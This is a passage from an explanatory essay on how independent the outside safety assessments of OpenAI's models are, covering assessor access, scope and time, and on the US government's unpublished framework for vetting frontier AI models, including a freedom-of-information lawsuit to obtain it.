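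OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason involved inappropriately sharing information with outside collaborators, and worries that this will make others more cautious. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

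METR also wanted a wider scope. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed assessment is less expansive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company should not have the final say on so much of what assessors investigate. The magazine has a stake because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm many of the restrictions the article describes.

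Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, and notes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may still help OpenAI make its models safer, but that is different from telling the public whether they are fixed.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. This is an important protection, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why information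 was withheld when it cannot see that information.

The new arrangements do give assessors much more time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. Six people from Apollo working full-time for four months would have about 500 working days, so they could read more of the records themselves.

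But the extra time does not broaden what the assessors will examine. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an assessor's main function. Most of the work concerns training and internal use. None of the agreements calls for an assessor to apply OpenAI's framework to the evidence for a particular release and report whether it would have reached the same decision.

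Anthropic made its promise first, but the promise alone does not give outsiders access. The same tests apply to Anthropic: how much its evaluators can see, whom they can interview without permission, and whether they can publish findings about a model the company has withheld.

### The unpublished US framework

The US government has also been developing a framework for assessing frontier models but does not plan to publish it. Semafor reports that the framework deals with cybersecurity risks and that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Politico's sources say the vetting would focus on top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software.

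It is unclear what happens if a model does badly. Semafor describes a request to submit models, which a developer can treat as advice. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) instead describes a framework for deciding which models companies can release, which would give the government a veto. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that the government is willing to intervene by other means.

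The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to obtain it. In September the government released 132 pages of records, with nearly everything of substance redacted. Marcus found they revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy plans to continue the case.

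Semafor's columnist thinks the government may have little to hide yet, because the science is immature, the private sector knows more about it, and the main benefit of testing is to give officials an early look at what is coming. He adds that this knowledge could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private anyway. He concedes that nobody would trust secret tests for medicines or cars.

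Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, argues that when only a few powerful people know the criteria and reasons for a decision, secrecy invites corruption and lets avoidable mistakes go uncorrected. Mistakes can go uncorrected even when officials act in good faith. If the government's test overstated the danger of one kind of model, outside researchers could not point out the error, and officials might repeat it with every release.

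As with developers' own tests, there is a stronger case for keeping the details secret than the procedure. Officials could keep unpatched software flaws secret and still publish who makes the decision, what kind of result causes concern and how a company can appeal. If Semafor is right that the framework is still rudimentary, the government would lose little by admitting that and inviting corrections. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic have at least discussed the framework with the White House, while a competitor that has not would have to prepare its model without knowing what officials will look for.
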